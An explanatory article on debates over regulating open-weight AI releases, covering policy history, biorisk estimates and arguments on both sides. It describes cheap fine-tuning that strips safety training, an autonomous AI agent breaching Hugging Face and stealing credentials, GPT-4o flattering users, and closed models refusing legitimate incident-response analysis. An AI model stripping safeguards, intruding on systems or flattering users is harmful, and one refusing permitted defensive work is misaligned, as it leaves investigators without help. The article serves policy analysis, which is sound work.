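# Arguments and rhetoric in debates over regulating the release of open-weight AI models

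## What is an open-weight model, and what limits on release have been proposed?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through an app, website or programming interface that it controls. Llama 4 from Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed. Companies, officials and researchers have argued since 2023 over whether governments should limit the publication of weights. The debate intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems.

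### Weights, fine-tuning, distillation and safeguards

A language model produces text by converting the words it receives into numbers, putting them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and converting the result into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. They begin as random values. In training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve its predictions. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file, which can be copied at almost no cost.

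Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may take and use without restriction. In most of the well-known "open" releases, the developer publishes the weights but not the data or the training code, so these models are not strictly "open source". A closed model stays closed only while its developer keeps the weights secure, although there was no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

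Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. A company might train a general model on a few thousand medical notes, or on text in a language the original developer neglected. This takes far less data, skill and computing power than building a model from nothing. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but the job runs on their machines, where they can inspect or refuse it.

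Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, records the answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. This does not require access to the strong model's weights, so it works on closed models too, and it is one way that open models gain the abilities of closed ones.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are built into the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse requests such as one for help making a nerve agent. Others run alongside the model on the developer's servers. Filters screen questions and answers, and monitoring identifies accounts with a pattern of abuse. When a developer publishes the weights, they include only the trained refusals, so people who run the model themselves must install their own filters and monitoring if they want them.

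### What changes on the day of publication

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, analyses the consequences of releasing model weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Its analysis centres on the developer's loss of control.

Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Hugging Face and GitHub, the sites where developers share models and code, can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues think that this deters many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who already has the weights can still post them elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator that a government could order to remove it. The publisher of an open-weight model also cannot fix a flaw in the copies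 people already have. It can only offer a corrected version and hope that they switch, whereas a company can fix its closed model for every user at once.

The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. Requests to a closed model pass through its developer's computers, whereas an open-weight model runs on a machine that the user owns or rents. Hospitals and banks value this because they can use the model without sending confidential records to a third party, but it also hides abuse. As NTIA pointed out, however, large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which gives regulators a point of control that they lack with a small model on a laptop.

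Finally, anyone can modify the model, including its refusals. A person who fine-tunes the weights on harmful examples can undo the safety training and pass the altered version on to others. Users can also get forbidden answers from closed models by wording their prompts in certain ways (jailbreaking), but there the developer can respond. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through harmless-looking changes. The most promising defence is to remove harmful material from the data before training. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

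### The limits on offer

Proposals for limiting release range from measures that require almost nothing of developers to outright bans. The table lists them in rough order of severity.

| Limit | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Monitoring by government | Little or nothing, beyond answering requests for information while officials track what models can do |
| Transparency duties | Publish, or give to a regulator, a description of the model, its training data and its test results |
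| Pre-release testing | Check the model for dangerous capabilities before publishing it, possibly with outside auditors |
| Liability | Pay for harm that the model helps to cause, and therefore insure against it or hold back a risky release |
| Export control of weights | Obtain a licence before sending the weights to certain countries |
| Ban on using certain foreign models | Take the named models out of its own products; the foreign developer may be beyond the law's reach |
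| Ban on release above a capability threshold | Measure the model against the threshold and keep the weights private if it exceeds it |

The order is only rough because much depends on the drafting. A requirement to test models before release, for example, is a transparency duty if the result has no legal consequence, but a ban above a threshold if models that fail cannot be released. The test also has to differ from one designed for a closed model. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so testing with them in place reveals little about how the model will behave when someone misuses it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harmful purposes and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. This is the right method, although OpenAI was reporting on its own product.

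If a stranger fine-tunes a published model and a third person uses the result to commit a crime, the original developer is two steps removed from the harm. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be liable in such a case. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined liability with other duties.

Export controls suit closed models far better than open ones. A developer that keeps its weights on a guarded server can send them to one country and not another, as a licence requires. A public download is available everywhere at once, so a licensing rule that covered open weights would be a ban in effect, meaning a rule that does not explicitly forbid open release but that no open release could satisfy. A duty to withdraw a model after release or to monitor its users would also be a ban in effect. Much of the dispute over particular bills is about whether they contain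 such a requirement.

None of the proposed thresholds for banning a model's release is very good. Size and computing power are easy to measure but are poor indicators of danger. NTIA observed that people produce AI-generated child sexual abuse material with open models well below 10 billion parameters, the size at which its inquiry began. Capability tests measure danger more directly but are harder to do reliably. NTIA looked at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow, so as not to hold open models to a stricter standard than equally dangerous alternatives. This principle is fair, but Bengio and colleagues point out that each release in a series can add an acceptably small risk while the total grows large.

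Some proposals offer options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In a staged release, the developer gives the weights to vetted researchers first, then widens access depending on whether problems emerge. Both schemes allow more openness than a flat ban, but a full release still can't be undone.

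### Policy since 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comment in February 2024 and received 332 responses. In a fact sheet released with its report on 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the models then available. In the full report, which is more guarded, NTIA found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Quoting only half of this finding is misleading. NTIA also wanted the government to set risk thresholds in advance, decide which models should be tested before their weights were released, and keep the option of restricting models. It admitted that the government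 lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

On 13 January the outgoing administration announced the only one of these American measures to put legal controls on weights. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) described a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. The rule expressly left open-weight models uncontrolled, so it was not a precedent for restricting them, although participants in the debate sometimes cite it as one. It also exempted closed models above that threshold if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model, so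 each stronger open release would have narrowed the set of closed models under control.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration said that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May 2026, that the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule, which remained legally in effect but unenforced. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported the same position in its mid-year review. Many accounts describe the rule as withdrawn, which is accurate only in practice, because of the 2025 announcement.

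By then, American policy had moved towards encouraging open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said they had "geostrategic value" and left the decision on release to the developer. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected.

The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, but Article 53 exempts some open developers from part of them. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. It then need not draw up the technical documentation required of other developers, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act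 presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American export threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Act sets no level of capability above which publication is illegal. A voluntary code of practice followed in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that it steers developers towards safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring is so hard after an open release.

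The question came back to Washington in July 2026 with Kimi K3 and talk of a ban on Chinese models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a limit on open release could achieve depends partly on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. The usual figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, but the change is too small to call a trend. Older, larger estimates are still cited. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 gives a lag of roughly a year, based on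 Epoch data from 2025, and a 2024 Epoch study found lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

The lag varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a newer result, dated 16 October 2026, for cyber capabilities alone. In that field, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. Neither result replaces the general average of four months, but that figure predates Kimi K3. The cyber lag is the more relevant one for anyone worried about misuse.

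NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model first showing a capability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because afterwards the capability is permanently available. NTIA's own report took nine months from the order that commissioned it. On Epoch's general estimate, a study of that length that began when a capability first appeared in a closed model would finish well after the open version was released.

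### Who takes part

Developers of closed models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to their systems, though OpenAI and Google have also published the weights of some models. Developers of open-weight models include Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. Hosting platforms, above all Hugging Face, store and distribute the weights. Start-ups, universities and other users build on models they could not afford to train. Investors own stakes in companies on both sides. Officials write rules, enforce them or test models, as those at the UK's AI Security Institute do. AI safety groups, mostly non-profits concerned with the gravest risks, do research, draft proposals and lobby for them.

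## Why do some people want limits on releasing model weights?

People who want limits on release work at AI companies, think tanks, universities and AI safety groups, and they disagree about how strict the limits should be. Most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.
2. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards built into them.
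3. Nobody can monitor what people do with their copies.
4. Some capabilities help attackers more than defenders.
5. Therefore, above some level of capability, someone should check a model for danger before its developer publishes the weights.

The first three premises describe how open-weight models work, and few people reject them outright. The claim that some capabilities favour attackers is much more controversial. The conclusion also leaves a lot to argue about, including where the level lies, who does the checking and what happens to a model that fails.

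### Irreversibility, removable safeguards and unmonitored use

People with very different views on policy accept the technical premises. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) states all three, and its co-authors include researchers from Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) states them too. Staff of the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote that framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. A company that publishes open weights itself therefore concedes that they carry "distinct, irreversible risks".

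Wrongly releasing a dangerous model is harder to fix than wrongly withholding a safe one, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

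This is a good reason for care before a release, but it applies equally to harmless models, so it cannot show that any particular release is a mistake. Waiting also leaves researchers and businesses without the model, and it prevents very little if a rival publishes an equally capable one in the meantime.

Removing a model's safeguards takes little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about 100 examples. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can also reverse the defences of models that researchers have tried to make tamper-resistant, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose makers have deliberately removed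 the refusals, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the objection that safeguards can be removed from closed models too. Researchers removed those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. Limits on publishing weights would not prevent that. But OpenAI runs the service, so it can refuse a fine-tuning job or shut the service down.

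The size of the best models is a better reason for doubt. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. An amateur with a laptop is therefore a less plausible threat, but amateurs can still rent computing power and download a copy whose safeguards someone more skilled has already removed.

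Casper and colleagues report mixed results for the most promising defence, filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In several experiments filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but one team found it ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but badly for behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody knows yet whether it can work for hacking, where attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

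The loss of monitoring also makes a deepfake or a phishing campaign harder to trace. A company that serves a closed model can watermark its output, but users of an open model can remove the watermark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, so companies that never released weights bear some of the risk too. The difference in monitoring is one of degree, though, as Tse and colleagues admit that closed providers also have a limited view of what their customers finally do with a model.

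### Attack and defence in biology and computing

Irreversible and unmonitored release would be much less worrying if every dangerous capability helped defenders at least as much as attackers. In July 2026 more than a hundred companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded in a statement published by the company. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more, using biology as his main example.

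Amodei fears that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. Someone who starts an epidemic has to succeed only once, in one place, and the infection then spreads on its own. The defenders have to notice the outbreak, develop a vaccine, test it on thousands of people, manufacture it and deliver it to most of a population. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. It was extraordinarily fast for vaccine development, but the pandemic still killed millions of people before most of the world had been vaccinated.

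Software is different because defenders can change it. A company can run a model over its own code, find a flaw before an attacker does and send every customer a fix at almost no cost per copy. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open weights, since defenders can run the model on their own machines without depending on a few closed providers. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the defence of infrastructure may keep up with attackers, but that human bodies are "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". But software fixes only help defenders who install them, and many hospitals and factories run old software for years.

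The claim about biology also has weak points, because the attack may not be quick. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) interviewed biologists who disagreed strongly about how hard it is to make a virus from published information. Some said new students need months to carry out the procedures, even under supervision. He guessed that about 20% of people with a laboratory biology doctorate, and about 1% of science and engineering graduates, could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

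Even without a vaccine, companies that sell synthetic DNA can prevent some attacks by checking their customers and refusing suspicious orders. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if frontier models also had to be closed and protected against jailbreaking, and DNA companies had to screen orders. Supporters of limits can fairly cite this result, but it covers all the measures together and does not show how much closed weights would contribute.

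Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions, but it can settle only part of them. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack. The balance between attack and defence also depends on how fast hospitals update their software and how well governments prepare for epidemics, which tests of a model cannot measure.

### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

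Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimated the biological risk from open-weight models in June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that publishing the weights of models with this ability would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody publishes such models and the closed ones have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. "In expectation" means the figure is an average over all possible outcomes, most of which involve no attack.

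He gives two inputs. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and open release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying them gives

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year,

which is less than a third of his total. An increase of 0.15% would give 45,000. To reach 100,000 from pandemics of exactly COVID's size, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, which is a stretch for "somewhat more than 0.1%".

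The rest has to come from outcomes worse than COVID. Greenblatt describes the harm as heavy-tailed, which means that rare, extreme events make up much of the average. A pandemic could be far deadlier than COVID, or publicity about a first attack could inspire imitators, as happens with mass shootings. He does not say how much each contributes. Suppose, for example, that the increase is 0.15%, and that nine in ten of the pandemics kill 30 million people each while the tenth kills 400 million. The average is then 67 million deaths per pandemic, which gives about 100,000 deaths a year. Many other combinations would give the same total, so the headline figure depends heavily on extreme outcomes that nobody can measure.

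The result is also proportional to the added chance of a pandemic. With deaths held at 30 million, an increase of 0.01% gives 3,000 expected deaths a year, and an increase of 1% gives 300,000. There is little historical evidence for choosing between them, because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic on purpose. Greenblatt says his number depends a lot on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

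Righetti's report provides a partial check. He asked what would happen if AI coached people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, with no new precautions. He counted only attacks by individuals and very small groups.

| Estimate | Event counted | Yearly chance | Deaths per event | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Pandemic like COVID-19, with worse outcomes possible | Rises by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points | About 30 million for COVID itself | About 100,000 |
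| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker, with at least 10,000 deaths | Rises from 0.15% to 1.0% | About 2.5 million | About 12,000 |

Righetti expects more frequent epidemics than Greenblatt but much smaller ones. Multiplying his inputs gives roughly 21,000 extra deaths rather than his published 12,000, because the published figures summarise a simulation in which every input varies. His 90% range for total deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Greenblatt's figure is towards the high end of what this range allows but not absurd, especially as Righetti leaves out states and larger terrorist groups. Righetti also puts COVID's death toll at 20 million, which would reduce the result of Greenblatt's basic multiplication to 20,000.

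Vasco Grilo calculated in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Greenblatt's post that epidemics of all kinds already cause about 2.4 million expected deaths a year. An extra 100,000 would increase that by about 4%.

Greenblatt's estimate compares open release with well-protected closed models, and this is his most contestable assumption. He noted that companies were then offering OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 without such protection, and he thought it quite plausible, perhaps 35% likely, that o3 could already give this level of help. If an attacker can get the same help from a closed model, publishing weights adds fewer deaths than he estimated.

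People who quote the 100,000 deaths as a case for a ban also leave out Greenblatt's conclusion that release at this level is probably good on balance. He values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But open weights also let researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under control. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 30%, so even a small reduction would be worth a great deal to him. He declines to campaign for release, which he calls "a large tax in blood", and thinks that people who share his priorities should not campaign against it.

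One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with far smaller ones. If that is right, much of the research benefit would remain under a limit on the most capable releases, and Greenblatt's comparison of risks and benefits could favour such a limit. He expects the risks of release to outweigh the benefits anyway once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times faster, copy themselves and survive without human help, or significantly speed up research on bioweapons. Good DNA screening could make release favourable again, since he thinks it would remove most of the risk at the capability level he analysed.

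### Testing, tiers and thresholds

Support for checking models before release extends well beyond people who fear the worst outcomes. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls for more American open releases but would still have each model pass an independent risk evaluation first. Among those who favour limits, the disagreement is about what the check should lead to.

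Anthropic's request is the least specific. In the July statement, Amodei called for mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. He wrote that whether open models are riskier should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He approved of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Anthropic, which sells closed models, denies wanting a ban on open ones. Amodei regards powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian states as the greater danger, and proposes chip controls and action against distillation to address it.

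He does not say in his summary of the policy what happens to a model that fails, so it is unclear whether he wants a transparency duty or a restriction above a threshold. Applying the same test to both kinds of model would also be unequal in practice, since a closed model could pass with the help of its filters and monitoring, while an open one would have to pass without them. Supporters can reply that open models do carry more risk. Tse and colleagues account for this difference from the start and want the level of capability that triggers concern to be lower for open models.

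Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which most models would stay open. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose identity and credentials the developer had checked, much as UK Biobank controls access to its health data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, where they could run experiments without holding the weights. Özcan and colleagues would have national AI safety institutes set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

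Tiered access would preserve much of the research value that a flat ban would destroy. But somebody has to pay for vetting and secure systems, and one careless or dishonest researcher can turn a restricted release into a public one. Licence terms are unlikely to help. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The scheme also does little about developers that refuse to take part.

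The simplest position to state is outright restriction of models above a threshold. The clearest current example is a set of draft Chinese government export rules, which Shivam describes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The rules would cover models trained with 10^26 operations, models with two trillion or more parameters, and models ranked in the world's top ten. They would mainly affect transfers of the model itself, since foreign customers could still use some services online. The rules are not final, and they would protect national advantage as well as safety.

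A fixed line is easier to enforce than a judgement about risk. The ranking is an odd choice, though, because a model's place in the top ten depends partly on what competitors do, so it could fall out of the restricted class without becoming any less dangerous. In the United States, a licensing rule would also raise a constitutional question, because it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

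### Alexander's case for waiting

Some people who take the dangers seriously think that campaigning for limits now would be a mistake. The blogger Scott Alexander, who belongs to the loose community that worries about AI catastrophe, expects that open weights will probably not be sustainable in the long run. But in August, Alexander (2026) argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* for leaving them alone for now.

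He argues that governments hate paying to prevent disasters and overreact once the first one has happened, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. So he thinks campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. In his view, a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminal hacking does not meet it, he argues, because hackers with open models would cause some billions of dollars in damage and governments would then act long before the internet collapsed.

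Bioterrorism is the harder case for him. He points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He expects that to be enough for a panicked government to "ban everything". He thinks that fighting the well-organised supporters of open weights before then would use up all the safety movement's goodwill and fail anyway. Greenblatt had reached a similar view a year earlier. He was unpersuaded by the idea of opposing relatively harmless releases to set a precedent for later ones, because it would mean a big fight for a doubtful gain.

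Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attackers twice as capable and the time it makes them a thousand times as capable. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get the public's attention.

Righetti's figures suggest that the objection is stronger than Alexander allows. They imply roughly a 5% chance per year that a lone attacker with AI help releases a synthesised virus, and so about a 90% chance that two years would pass without such an attack. Cruder attempts, like the anthrax mailing Alexander has in mind, would be more common and might serve as a warning. But a ban that followed the warning could not recall the weights already in circulation. Waiting is safe only if the models available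 when the first small disaster happens are still too weak to help with a large one.

Events so far roughly match Alexander's prediction that modest harm would come first and restraint soon after. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. By November 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba had kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private. But the companies may have been responding to their government more than to the attacks. The Chinese government announced its export proposal in the same month as CrowdStrike's findings, and an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson attributed the tightening to Beijing's view of these abilities as strategic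 assets.

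## Why do others want developers free to release weights?

The best-known statement of the case for free release is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. It makes five claims for open weights:

1. More people can build with AI, because they need neither train a model themselves nor pay frontier prices for every task.
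2. Developers and their suppliers have to compete, which lowers prices and spreads the gains.
3. Customers control their own data and models, so no single provider can lock them in.
4. Defenders get models that can match those of attackers.
5. Outside researchers can examine the models, find flaws and develop safeguards.

The claims about access, competition and control are economic, while those about defence and scrutiny concern safety. Either group could be true without the other, since a model might save hospitals money and also help criminals hack their systems. Amodei accepts the economic claims almost entirely but disputes the safety ones.

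The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories therefore accept much of the technical case for limits, but they reject prohibition and ask instead for public money and computing power for start-ups and researchers. They warn against "premature restrictions" but do not specify when a restriction would no longer be premature.

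### Access, competition and customer control

Once a model's weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can run it and sell access, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of computing. Customers can then use a cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when they need one. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, published by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Frank describes a founder who cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing. Lindy, a company that sells an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash. These are anecdotes from people who were pleased to have switched, but Amodei doesn't dispute the general point, and in a statement published by Anthropic he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

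Open weights are free only to people who have the hardware to run them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls AI models "impure public goods" because they need computing power and energy to be useful. Few organisations can supply these on a large scale or provide the further training and oversight that a working service requires, so the paper proposes that governments build public infrastructure for open models. The letter's request for more computing power for start-ups suggests that its signatories see the same problem.

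Some uses need the model to run locally. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) mentions cars and rescue drones, which cannot wait even tens of milliseconds for an answer from a distant data centre and must keep working when the connection fails. But a developer could license its weights to a car manufacturer under contract without releasing them publicly, although it would have to trust the manufacturer to keep them secure.

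The claim about competition depends on what customers would pay if they had no alternative. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says he would pay ten times today's prices without hesitation. A handful of closed developers could capture that difference, but a free model that is nearly as good limits what they can charge. Alderson admits that such high prices may never arise, because faster hardware could make it easier to train a good enough model. According to Tech Policy Press, open models account for about a third of usage but only 4% of the value captured. Those figures fit the claim that open models are cheap for users, but they also mean that the developers of open models earn little from them and may stop publishing them.

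Even if all this is correct, how far it counts against a limit depends on which models the limit would cover. The letter advises companies to reserve frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and to use smaller, specialised ones everywhere else. If companies follow that advice, most of the savings would come from models well below the frontier, which a capability threshold would not restrict. Downward pressure on the price of frontier models would be harder to preserve, since only a strong open model can restrain the price of a strong closed one.

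Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 is a more concrete example of why customers might want control. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls, according to a notice reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). It restored access on 1 July. Anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model for nearly three weeks, whereas a company running its own copy of an open-weight model could have carried on.

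Running a copy takes machines and skilled staff, however, and many companies would rent both from a cloud provider and so depend on that provider instead. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, warn that open-weight models are no "panacea" for democratising AI or making it accountable. Still, moving an open model between cloud providers is easier than replacing a closed model that only one company sells.

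### Defence and outside scrutiny

The letter argues that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, so that they can detect, simulate and respond to threats. Amodei answers that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and thinks it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. The letter makes a slightly weaker claim than the one he rejects, saying only that open models "broaden defensive capability". But its case for release depends on something close to the stronger claim, because a benefit to defenders is no reason for release if attackers benefit more.

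Its examples all come from computer security. It does not mention biology, Amodei's main example.

Frank argues that would-be biological attackers are held back more by a lack of expertise, laboratories and materials than by a lack of written information, and that Congress should strengthen biosecurity controls instead of restricting models. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute partly support him, since DNA screening was among the measures that lowered their estimate of the risk. But Frank's proposal implies that the present controls are too weak, and a model released before Congress strengthened them could not be recalled.

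Supporters of release argue that it helps outsiders scrutinize models. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, none of which they can do through a chat window. The developer of a closed model can alter or withdraw it halfway through a study. The letter adds that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and Brookings points out that only the developer's staff can examine how these models work inside.

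In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the safety benefits of having many people inspect a program mostly don't carry over to open weights. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of source code, but weights are billions of numbers with no such line. Amodei likewise doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, though he mentions promising research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that could make open-weight models safer.

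Scrutiny is also possible without public release, since vetted researchers could study the weights under the tiered schemes that Özcan and colleagues favour. But whoever does the vetting can exclude awkward critics, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but not for open weights, which developers can't recall after release.

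### The attack on Hugging Face

Both sides cite an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

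They first tried frontier models sold by other companies. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Brookings quotes a Hugging Face post naming Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company.

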